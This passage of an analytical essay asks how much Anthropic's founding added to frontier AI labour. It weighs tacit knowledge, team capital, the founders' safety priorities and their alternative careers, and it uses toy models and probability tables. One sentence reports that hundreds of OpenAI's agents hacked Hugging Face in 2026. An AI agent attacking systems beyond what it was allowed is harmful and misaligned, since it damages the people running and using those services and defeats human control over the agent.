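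Li and colleagues built a system of AI agents to recover all three kinds of tacit knowledge and tested it on 40 recent papers. On average, the programs it wrote performed within about 10% of the papers' original code. So someone who has related code to read and can run experiments freely can recover a good deal of tacit knowledge.

Very few people could run experiments freely at GPT-3's scale. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million in compute, and that the whole project, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, cost about $49 million. If these rough figures are about right, three-quarters of the compute went on work other than the final run. Brown, Mann and their colleagues learned from that work at OpenAI's expense. Another team would have had to pay to learn some of the same things, or hire someone who already knew them.

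*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that learners need to work alongside someone more experienced, so the spread of tacit knowledge depends on how much time the experts have. This also makes hiring slow. When an experienced engineer leaves, the laboratory loses a teacher as well as a worker, and the replacement takes longer to train. The new employer gains a teacher, so Anthropic's first recruits from outside OpenAI could learn from people who had trained GPT-3. A laboratory founded by newcomers would have lacked this advantage.

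All this suggests that a laboratory without such experience would have been delayed, but not permanently behind. DeepMind's engineers gained their own experience by training Gopher, and software such as Megatron-LM put some of the tacit knowledge into code that anyone could download. An engineer with GPT-3 experience was probably most valuable to a new laboratory in 2021, and less valuable each year as more people trained models of that size. An engineer who kept working at the frontier would be an exception, because each new model there brings problems that nobody has met before.

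### Teams worth more than their members

Team-specific capital is what colleagues learn about each other, such as whose results to trust without checking, who notices which kind of mistake, and how to disagree without wasting much time. A rich enough rival could in principle acquire individuals' tacit knowledge by hiring them one at a time, but it could not acquire team-specific capital that way.

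Data on heart patients provide some of the clearest evidence that people perform better with colleagues they have worked with before. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* uses US Medicare records on two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in that shared experience lowered the share of patients who died within 30 days by 10–14 percent.

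Inventors are a closer comparison to AI researchers. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied American patent holders whose co-inventors had died. They attributed the survivors' losses mainly to the end of close collaborations that had grown more valuable over time. The value of working together can also survive a change of employer. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who had worked together were likely to move to a new firm together when their employer went bankrupt, and that those who did became more productive.

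A simple sum shows what this could mean for OpenAI and Anthropic. Let each person produce one unit of work alone, and let every pair who have worked together add a further amount, c. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

output = n + c × n(n − 1)/2

Seven people built GPT-3's models and training infrastructure, which makes 21 pairs. Three of them went to Anthropic and four did not. If the four had stayed together, the split would have left

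the three at Anthropic: 3 + 3c

the other four: 4 + 6c

The two groups together now produce 7 + 9c, compared with 7 + 21c before, because twelve of the 21 pairs broke up, while three moved intact and six stayed behind. If c is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, total output falls from 9.1 to 7.9, or about 13%, until both groups have built up experience with new colleagues. Team-specific capital therefore makes Anthropic's founders harder to replace as a group, but it also means their departure destroyed some of what had made the GPT-3 team productive.

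The sum counts all pairs equally, which is surely wrong. Big Technology describes a tight-knit circle around Amodei. If the most valuable working relationships were in that circle, the founders took more than their share of the team's capital with them, and a rival group of equally able strangers would have started well behind. Some of the relationships they left behind may have hindered their work. Clark told Big Technology that before the split the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views and the other half working.

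## The view that skills could be replaced but priorities could not

The views that Clark and his colleagues had to keep arguing for at OpenAI were probably harder to hire for than their skills. OpenAI might have found other engineers as good as Brown and Mann, but engineers who worried less about the dangers of AI might have made different choices in the same jobs. This suggests a third position on the founders, that plenty of people had their skills but few also had their priorities.

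In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes a similar view as Anthropic's founding premise, which was that the world would be better off if the people building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans) understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in late summer 2026, partly because of doubts about whether the company's existence had made the world better.

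80,000 Hours relied on a similar distinction in its early advice on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If a donor turned down a job at a bank, the runner-up would do the work about as well but would probably keep the money. A capable runner-up therefore reduces a person's impact less when the two have different aims.

For a researcher worried about AI, the equivalent of the donations is whatever they do differently because of that worry, such as arguing for a later release or moving compute to safety tests. The equivalent of the banking is the rest of the job, which may include making models more capable. If a safety-minded researcher does almost nothing differently from an indifferent one, they contribute only skill, and more skill speeds up the laboratory's work. Anyone who thinks the race is dangerous should then prefer a less able person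 in the job.

People can act on their priorities more in some jobs than in others. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document describing how it should behave. Two equally able people with different values would probably write different documents. Pre-training gives researchers less scope, because they are trying to reduce the loss whether or not they worry about the risks of AI. Among the founders, Dario Amodei had the most scope to act on his priorities, because as chief executive he could influence which models the company trained and when it released them. Brown also had a say in those plans as a founder, but his engineering would have been much the same whatever he thought about the risks.

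### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's appeal

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is the argument from priorities, applied to companies instead of single jobs. Coxon also asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is the general argument for replaceability.

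Coxon wanted the laboratories to slow down together, through agreements between American companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. If every laboratory kept to such an agreement, none would take the place of another that stopped, so neither argument would justify continuing. But a single resignation can at most make an agreement slightly more likely.

In the thread, Coxon doesn't say who would take over his work. A replacement who didn't care about safety would probably do it little harm, since the job gave Coxon few chances to act on his concerns. Resigning gave him a much better chance to do so. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of talking up the company's value. The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's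 *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Few people would have read the same thread from someone outside the industry.

A month later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which also asked researchers to quit. Bengio grants that people inside the companies have far more information and resources for doing good than the public has. But he rejects each American company's claim that only it would deploy the technology morally, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. He also thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. If he is right, safety-minded employees mostly contribute their skills rather than their priorities.

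Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it and similar groups lack time and people. The essay is therefore partly a recruiting appeal. His case also depends less on who fills the vacancies, because the outside groups would still gain the people who joined them even if the companies replaced everyone who left with somebody equally able.

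### Who takes the jobs of those who leave

Many safety researchers fear this kind of replacement. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon did and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of companies' AI systems.

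Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, restates the fear as a claim about the labour market. The post responds to the same call to leave, though it names neither Coxon nor Bengio. Halberstadt argues that plenty of very good engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if someone refuses an alignment job there, it will go to someone just as good who does not care about the risk of extinction. In Halberstadt's view, the refusal won't slow the company down at all, and the replacement will prefer research that helps the current model get released over research that might still work on much more capable ones.

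A commenter called RationalElf replied that if equally able people would do the job as well, that would be a reason to boycott it. The safety-minded could leave the alignment teams to them and work somewhere like METR, which is also short of talented people and can probably use only those who care about extinction. RationalElf thus follows the displaced workers one step further than Halberstadt did. If the runner-up for a job at Anthropic cares about safety and would otherwise do useful work at METR, METR loses something when someone else gets the job. A runner-up who is indifferent to safety would have gone to an ordinary software company, so safety research loses nothing.

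RationalElf doubted the premise, believing that alignment posts at the leading companies sometimes stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates. RationalElf's evidence was that many acquaintances in such jobs were unreliable or had long unproductive spells. But companies could have such employees either because few good people apply or because they choose badly among many good applicants. Halberstadt's evidence is no firmer, since the companies' high pay and prestige attract applicants without showing how good they are.

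The two disagree less about what people should do. Halberstadt advises anyone with a more useful safety job outside the companies to keep it, and mainly addresses people who would otherwise write ordinary software. For them, the large number of indifferent applicants is a reason to take an alignment job, provided they can influence the company's decisions. Halberstadt suggests that they state publicly, before joining, what would make them resign, and coordinate with colleagues if it happens.

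If few qualified people are available, refusing the job might slow the company, but it would also leave it with a weaker safety team. In that case, Bengio's appeal looks better if it reaches people like Coxon, who work on capabilities, and riskier if it mostly draws people away from safety teams. Halberstadt concedes in a footnote that the case for taking alignment jobs seems to justify taking capabilities jobs too, and distinguishes them only by a sense that capabilities research is plainly bad and alignment research is a borderline case.

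### The same post in 2021

The pool of potential hires in 2021 differed from the one Halberstadt describes. Anthropic had no product or reputation of its own, so an engineer who cared little about safety had less reason to choose it over Google. The AI safety community could supply people who did care, but few had GPT-3 experience. Anthropic could therefore realistically have replaced a founder with someone less able who had the same priorities, while OpenAI was more likely to hire someone able but indifferent to safety. Exceptions included Leike, who was both able and concerned about safety when OpenAI hired him to lead its alignment team.

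To compare them, let a be the total output of the person in a post, with the founder's set at 1, and f the share of it that goes into safety:

safety work = a × f

capabilities work = a × (1 − f)

Let w be the harm done by one unit of capabilities work, measured against the good done by one unit of safety work. The net value of filling the post is

value = a × f − w × a × (1 − f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the founder puts 30% of their effort into safety. An equally able hire who is indifferent to safety puts in 10%, because the employer requires some safety work. A less able hire puts in 30%, like the founder, but gets only 70% as much done.

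| Who fills the post | Safety work | Capabilities work | Value if w = 0.2 | Value if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Equally able, indifferent | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| Weaker, equally concerned | 0.21 | 0.49 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The founder is better than the indifferent hire no matter how harmful capabilities work is, but better than the weaker hire only if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, the founder's extra ability does more harm than good. The same threshold applies when comparing the founder with nobody, which is often the relevant comparison for Anthropic because most of its jobs might not have existed if the group had not founded it.

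The founding also opened a vacancy at OpenAI. Suppose a founder would otherwise have stayed there, and an indifferent newcomer of equal ability fills the old post. OpenAI then does 0.2 units less safety work and 0.2 units more capabilities work. If the founder works at Anthropic just as before, the field as a whole gains 0.1 units of safety work and 0.9 units of capabilities work. This is the same as adding one indifferent hire, because the founder's priorities have only moved from one company to another.

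The founding could do better than that only if the founders could act on their priorities more at their own company. If a founder's safety share rises from 30% to 50% after the move, the field gains 0.3 units of safety work and 0.7 of capabilities work, the same as adding a second founder with the original 30% share. Clark's complaint about time spent persuading colleagues makes some rise plausible, although a start-up also has to raise money and keep up with richer rivals.

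### Evidence that priorities changed decisions

People's stated beliefs are poor evidence of how much their priorities matter, partly because leaders at rival companies say such similar things. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Bengio writes that Altman and Amodei both gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. According to paddo, Amodei largely agreed with Coxon when responding to his resignation, but then set out a plan in which Anthropic would still develop more AI.

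Decisions would be better evidence, especially where Anthropic and a rival faced the same trade-off with similar information and chose differently. One company might have delayed a release that the other went ahead with, or used a larger share of its compute for safety research. Internal records could show whether a particular person's objection changed the outcome. It would also help to know what an employer did differently after its most worried staff left.

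The public record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands, some of them expensive, and with a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards that more capable models require. Dropping a promise when it becomes burdensome suggests that competition outweighed priorities, though a company indifferent to safety might never have made the promise.

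Safety incidents are harder to interpret. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had no incident as severe. Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, thought this difference was partly luck. Benton also thought that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If so, the founders' priorities could be sincere and still change few decisions.

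Zarkesh describes how concern itself could speed up capabilities work. People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. An indifferent executive might settle for a profitable second place, but someone who thinks the leading company's values will shape the future has a reason not to. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh joined more than three years after the founding, so did not witness the first stage. If the account is accurate, the founders' priorities held back capabilities work more in 2021 than in 2026.

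## What the founders and early staff would otherwise have done

The amount of labour Anthropic's founding added to the field depends partly on A, the number of founders and early staff who would otherwise have left frontier work. Estimating A requires judging how badly they wanted to leave OpenAI and which other jobs would have suited them.

The answer also depends on why we suppose Anthropic never got started. If Altman had given Dario Amodei everything he asked for, few of the group would have had much reason to leave. If investors had turned the group down, they would have been just as unhappy at OpenAI as before. The second case is the better comparison because it removes only the company and leaves everything else as it was in December 2020.

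### Why the group left

The founders' early explanations for leaving OpenAI were mild. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), recorded about a year after the founding, Daniela Amodei said the seven had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed with one another. The bet was that AI research should scale models up and work on their safety at the same time. Dario Amodei said they had already been making this bet at OpenAI but came to want an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with it in mind. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Daniela Amodei describing the move as "running towards something versus running away from something".

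They sound more driven in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic filmed. They say none of them wanted to found a company, but they felt it was their duty. One recalls that in 2020 they could see from GPT-3 and the scaling laws what was coming, and feared reaching "the point of no return" if they did not act together soon. This fits what one of the people who left told Hao about rising training costs putting them "on a clock".

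In a 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Dario Amodei said that he and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about safety, but that this alone would not have made him leave. He found it hard to stay because he felt that he couldn't trust them and that their values were not what they said they were.

Hao's reporting in *Empire of AI* supports the part about distrust. She writes that several of those who left, including Amodei, had taken their concerns about Altman to individual board members. They believed he had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who objected think they still had a say. Hao also thinks the split was about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI was developed. The Financial Times reported in May 2021 that two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's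 direction after Microsoft invested. Matuschak quotes the passage in *Anthropic AI*.

All these accounts have weaknesses. The Amodeis were recruiting when they recorded the podcast, so they had little to gain from airing a feud. By 2026 Dario Amodei had the opposite incentive, because Anthropic's brand strategy was to present itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that year by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. Hao and the Journal both rely partly on unnamed sources, some of whom had probably taken sides.

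The accounts do agree that by late 2020 the group believed it had little influence over OpenAI's largest decisions and had to move quickly if it wanted to build frontier models anywhere else. They are much less clear on whether OpenAI could have done anything to keep the group.

### Staying at OpenAI

According to the Journal, Amodei had already considered quitting in 2017, when OpenAI's leaders briefly discussed selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. He thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason. In 2018 he agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised this. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire Altman if he did the job badly, which Amodei thought conflicted with the promise.

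A year later Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to Altman and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei was not to denigrate other people's projects. Up to this point, OpenAI had been able to keep him by changing his title or his place in the hierarchy.

Relations got much worse in 2020. Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March, Altman asked the leaders to review one another's work. Brockman's review accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way, and she answered it point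 by point.

Late that year Altman went to Dario Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. No chief executive would readily accept a head of research he had no authority over, so these terms came close to a refusal. They do suggest he could imagine staying under a different arrangement, though it's hard to see how OpenAI could have offered it without forcing out Brockman.

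The public statements from that December don't help us judge how bad things were. In OpenAI's announcement, Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new project, and Amodei told his colleagues they all shared the same goal. People often say such things when someone leaves a job, and Altman and Amodei also had lawyers negotiating the exit.

Other members of the group were less determined to leave. One co-founder says in the film that he had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could focus on safety, and that he didn't want to leave. He doubted that more AI labs would be good for the world, but he trusted the Amodeis. If they had gone elsewhere without starting a company, he might well have stayed. So might early staff such as Joseph and Askell, who seem to have left in January and February. Some of them may have left because Anthropic was an attractive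 place to work, rather than because they could no longer bear OpenAI.

Most of the founders' colleagues stayed at OpenAI, at least at first. Twenty-three of GPT-3's 31 authors did not join Anthropic in its early months, and Radford and Sutskever remained at OpenAI until 2024. Four of the seven people on the alignment team were still there at a later count. These people knew the same managers and could have found work elsewhere just as easily. But they had not chosen to leave, and most were not in Amodei's circle, so the founding group would probably have stayed at a lower rate.

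Someone worried about AI could also have stayed at OpenAI without feeling compromised. In the forum thread *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply*, which is about jobs there, Christiano answered that strong teams working to align the most advanced models make a good outcome more likely. He thought they would be useful even if alignment needed big new ideas, because somebody would have to test those ideas and apply them.

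### Moving to Google or DeepMind

Dario Amodei, Olah and Brown had all worked at Google Brain, one of Google's research laboratories. Google had the computers they needed, and DeepMind, which Google also owned, already had a large language model, Gopher. Either lab would surely have welcomed people who had already trained one.

It is less certain whether the founders would have wanted to go. Amodei had left Google for OpenAI in 2016 because OpenAI's researchers impressed him. Safety had also been a difficult subject at Google. One of the founders recalls in the film that he talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei and Olah worked on. The subject was more respectable by 2021, but a newcomer would still have had to argue for resources inside a very large company.

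What the founders would otherwise have done depends partly on why they left OpenAI. If Amodei left mainly because he distrusted Altman, he might have been satisfied working for someone else. If Hao is right that Amodei also wanted control, Google would have been a poor choice, since he would have had less say over its strategy than he had over OpenAI's.

Irving's career is the closest example of how such a move could have gone. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* says he led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on alignment, before he went to DeepMind in 2019. By July 2022 he was running DeepMind's scalable alignment team, according to Filan's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). His projects there included using one language model to find faults in another and getting models to support their claims with citations. So DeepMind let a safety researcher from OpenAI work with large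 models and lead a team.

He also helped make the models better, co-writing a 2022 paper on improving language models by letting them retrieve text from a collection of trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), according to ML Anthology's *Irving, Geoffrey*. Given this paper and the memo he circulated in favour of larger models, his move helped DeepMind's capabilities work as well as its safety work. A founder of Anthropic who went there would probably have contributed to both similarly, and one who had run GPT-3's training would have contributed more to capabilities.

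Irving eventually left the frontier companies and became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours reports that he then co-founded Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A founder who took a job at Google in 2021 might also have left after a few years, so an estimate for 2021 shouldn't be applied to 2026.

### Returning to a university

Kaplan was the only one of the seven founders with a professorship to go back to. He had been a physics professor for about six years when Dario Amodei drew him into AI by showing him results until he agreed that the models were very general. He says he had also got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. He worked only part-time for OpenAI, so he could have stopped in 2020 and kept his main job.

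Kaplan could even have continued some of his research on scaling laws, using small models that a university can afford. But in the film he says he was convinced that AI was on a very steep path, and that he couldn't pursue it as a physics professor partly because it required capital. He also wanted to build an institution with people he trusted. Hao reports that Kaplan was the first person Amodei, his former roommate, approached about leaving. Kaplan could plausibly have kept his chair and consulted for another laboratory, but he seems unlikely to have lost interest in large models.

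Several of the others had also trained as scientists. Dario Amodei had a doctorate in biophysics and said in 2022 that many of the seven were current or former physicists. After years away from physics, they would have found it hard to compete for physics posts, but a computer science department might gladly have hired someone who had led the work on GPT-3.

Olah had no undergraduate degree, so an ordinary academic post would have been difficult to get. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* describes how he won $100,000 through the Thiel Fellowship to work on his own projects, and later started Distill, a journal for clear explanations of research. AI labs had been willing to overlook the missing degree, so they were his most likely employers. His research interests might have led him back to a lab anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the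 hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says the question that needs answering is what is happening inside neural networks, and universities had few large ones to study.

The Amodeis took a similar view of safety research in general. In the podcast, they compare large models to a computing cluster or an office, as infrastructure for the work they cared about. Anyone who believed this would have been reluctant to take a job without access to a large model, even a secure and pleasant one.

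### Starting a nonprofit

The co-founder who was reluctant to leave also argued for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit and do only safety research. He says they chose a company instead out of pragmatism and honesty about their constraints. A nonprofit is the only alternative the group is known to have debated seriously.

In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano said in April 2021 that he had chosen to work full-time on a new nonprofit that would study how to make AI systems try to do what people want. The Alignment Research Center stayed small. Its post *ARC is hiring!* lists its research staff in early 2022 as Christiano and Mark Xu, with plans to hire one or two more. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had given it just over $260,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Anthropic had raised nearly 500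 times as much in its first funding round.

Christiano's organisation was small partly because it did theoretical work, which needs almost no computing power. The Amodeis could probably have raised much more money. Daniela Amodei had married Holden Karnofsky, who helped to create Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spent much of his fortune on AI safety, had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard about the departure, and went on to lead Anthropic's $124 million round. He was ambivalent even then, because he feared that another competitor would speed up AI. A nonprofit that promised not to compete might have suited him better.

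A nonprofit with $124 million would still have struggled to stay at the frontier. It could have paid for two projects at GPT-3's estimated cost, with a little left for salaries, but the next generation of models would have cost several times more. A laboratory spending $100 million a year would have needed most of what donors then gave to AI safety research. OpenAI had itself begun as a nonprofit and then turned to Microsoft for funding.

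A nonprofit could instead have bought access to other companies' models or studied smaller ones, but that would have taken its founders out of frontier capabilities work. Dario Amodei's last long memo at OpenAI suggests he didn't want that. According to the Journal, the memo distinguished companies that try to improve the world by selling products from companies that serve the public good by doing safety research and addressing AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market, which requires customers as well as donors.

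### Policy work and jobs outside AI

Clark could have moved into full-time policy work with very little disruption. CNAS's *Jack Clark* describes him as co-chair of the AI Index, Stanford's project to track AI progress, and of a working group at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He also wrote a newsletter read by more than ten thousand experts. CSET's *Jack Clark* adds a research fellowship at Georgetown University's centre for technology policy. He kept up some of this work after leaving OpenAI, and presented the latest AI Index at a Stanford HAI seminar on 31 March 2021 (*HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark*, 2021).

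He might conceivably have returned to journalism, which he had left in 2016. Before resigning from Bloomberg, he had offered to become its full-time AI reporter at double his salary, knowing it would refuse, but by 2021 an editor might have accepted such an offer.

Daniela Amodei, who calls herself a generalist, had the most options. She had been a congressional staffer and worked in international development before spending five and a half years at Stripe. When she left Stripe, she looked at public health, politics and other technology companies, and chose OpenAI because it was a nonprofit that badly needed managers. With her brother gone from OpenAI and Brockman's review still recent, she would have had little reason to stay, and she could easily have found a senior job at a start-up or a foundation.

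Brown had worked at start-ups and could have earned a good living almost anywhere in software, but he seems to have still been interested in large models. A critic of Anthropic writes that Brown was in late-stage talks with a company called Fathom Radiant about cheap access to a new kind of supercomputer shortly before he left OpenAI. McCandlish had reportedly come to OpenAI on a safety fellowship before he led the scaling-laws research, so he could have gone on to work on either safety or capabilities. It would have been surprising for either man to leave AI just as his work had begun to produce results.

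### Early staff from OpenAI and elsewhere

The eight early staff from OpenAI had different backgrounds. Mann and Henighan had worked on GPT-3 and could have done similar work at Google. Askell and Hernandez came from the policy side. Askell had written a 2019 paper with Irving arguing that AI safety needs social scientists, so she at least knew someone at DeepMind. A forum writer with second-hand knowledge says that other safety-minded people who left OpenAI around this time joined the nonprofit Redwood Research or worked on their own. The writer thinks many had become less hopeful about doing safety research at OpenAI without Dario Amodei.

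Anthropic also hired people who had never worked at OpenAI, or who had left it earlier. Their alternatives differed most from the founders', because they had no job at a frontier AI lab to go back to. An engineer at an ordinary software company would probably have stayed there. A doctoral student might have finished the degree, and someone in the AI safety community might have looked for a grant.

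Some would have found another way into frontier work. *Gods and Demons* describes online forums where people worried about AI were encouraged to take jobs at the big laboratories, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which were seen as most in need of watchdogs. Without Anthropic, more of these people would have applied to those two. Christiano's hiring plans suggest that small nonprofits could not have taken many. Probably fewer than half of the outside recruits would have been working on frontier models in 2021 or 2022.

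How much this matters depends on how many of them there were. Daniela Amodei said in the podcast that most of Anthropic's employees had worked together before in some form, at OpenAI, Google Brain, a university or a start-up. Complete strangers to the group were therefore a minority even a year after the founding. They also shouldn't be counted in A, because the replacement share already includes people who would never otherwise have entered frontier work.

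### Rough likelihoods

The percentages below are the author's judgement, rounded to the nearest five. They estimate where each person would have been working at the end of 2021 if the group had found no investors. The second column assumes that relations at OpenAI were bad but repairable, as Amodei's earlier decisions to stay suggest. The third assumes they had broken down completely, as his 2026 interview implies. The other four columns divide up the cases in which the person left OpenAI, so they add up to 100 in each row.

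| Person | Stays, if relations were repairable | Stays, if they had broken down | If leaving: Google, DeepMind or similar | If leaving: university | If leaving: nonprofit or policy | If leaving: outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 50 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Daniela Amodei | 50 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| Brown | 65 | 25 | 65 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Kaplan | 60 | 10 | 35 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
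| McCandlish | 60 | 25 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Olah | 55 | 25 | 55 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Clark | 45 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 65 | 10 |
| Early staff from OpenAI, on average | 65 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 |

For Kaplan, staying means continuing as a consultant. Daniela Amodei, Olah and Clark were not mainly doing capabilities work, so they drop out of the next step. That leaves six people with a clear record of building or scaling large models: Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Mann and Henighan. Let s be the chance that one of them stays at OpenAI, and g the chance that, having left, they go to Google, DeepMind or a similar laboratory. The chance that they are still doing frontier capabilities work is

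s + (1 − s) × g

For Dario Amodei this comes to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.55, or about 78%, if relations were repairable, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.55, or 57%, if they had broken down. Mann and Henighan are given the average for early staff. The middle column of the next table shows the average result for all six. The last column repeats the calculation with every g halved, in case people who had just left one big laboratory over trust and safety were much less willing to join another.

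| Relations at OpenAI | Share still doing frontier capabilities work | Share if g is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable | 81% | 71% |
| Broken down | 63% | 44% |

So A is about one of the six if relations were repairable and about two if they had broken down. Even the most pessimistic combination gives only a little over three. In the earlier example, where Anthropic opened 40 additional posts and the replacement share was a quarter, raising A from one to two adds less than one person to the field. The quarrel with Altman therefore makes little difference to the headcount, though it explains a lot about why Anthropic exists.

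Whether relations were repairable or broken matters more if some of the six each did the work of several ordinary researchers. Dario Amodei and Kaplan are the most likely to have given up frontier work if relations had broken down. If each of them did the work of five people, the gain to the field in the same example is about 13 researchers' worth of labour with repairable relations and about 16 with broken ones.

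The averages also leave out the influence the six would have had on one another's decisions. They were friends who had followed one another between employers for years, and all seven co-founders were still at Anthropic in 2026. If Dario Amodei had accepted an offer from DeepMind, several of the others would probably have gone with him, and nearly all six would have kept building large models. If he had started a nonprofit, some of them would have joined it, and OpenAI would have lost almost as much without any rival laboratory gaining from it.

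## How many people could build large language models in 2021

If the founders had given up frontier work, the field's loss would have depended on how many other people could do what they did. In 2021, that number was somewhere between the about two dozen people who had built and tested GPT-3 and the tens of thousands who did AI research of any kind. Most AI researchers had never trained a model on more than a handful of chips, but people outside OpenAI could learn how.

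### Counting people

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, has 31 authors, including all ten from the scaling-laws paper. Some of the 31 studied the model's biases or its possible misuse. Rethink Priorities puts the core team, which developed the model and tested its performance, at 25 people.

At the end of 2021, most of GPT-3's 31 authors were probably at OpenAI or Anthropic, and other laboratories had almost none. Eight were at Anthropic, where they made up about a quarter of the 30 people credited on *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022). Rewon Child had also left OpenAI, and helped to build large models for Microsoft and Nvidia and then for Google. Daniel Ziegler had gone to Redwood Research and Melanie Subbiah to a doctorate at Columbia University. OpenAI's papers from mid-2021 to early 2023 credit nearly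 all of the other 20, so OpenAI had probably kept about two-thirds of the 31.

Broader counts don't separate people who could train a large language model from people who worked on other problems, such as recognising faces. Element AI, a Canadian company, counted about 22,400 people who published at the leading AI conferences in 2018. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of computer and information research scientists in America at about 33,500 in 2021. Headcounts at the leading laboratories are closer, but still too broad. OpenAI had somewhat more than a hundred employees when GPT-3 came out and DeepMind had about a thousand, including managers, lawyers and people who worked on games.

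The most sought-after researchers earned far more than the median. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was a small nonprofit, according to its tax filing for that year. But he was already famous for his research, so his pay is poor evidence of what an able engineer on a training team could earn.

Rethink Priorities estimates that the average project to develop a model like GPT-3 spent $1.7 million on salaries and about 16 times as much on compute. Doubling everyone's pay would have raised the total by only 6%, so a laboratory that needed another good engineer had little reason to haggle over salary. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 81 for the ratio of compute to salaries, and it leaves out benefits and recruiting costs.

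Experience was also concentrated in a few companies, so an engineer who wanted to learn to build large language models in 2021 had few employers to choose from. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) credits Google, OpenAI and Meta with some of the largest training runs and a large share of the inventions behind language models.

### Teams that matched GPT-3's size

Looking at which groups outside OpenAI built similar models is a better test of supply than counting job titles, because each group that succeeded had enough skill. The table lists the best-known models, along with a smaller one that volunteers built.

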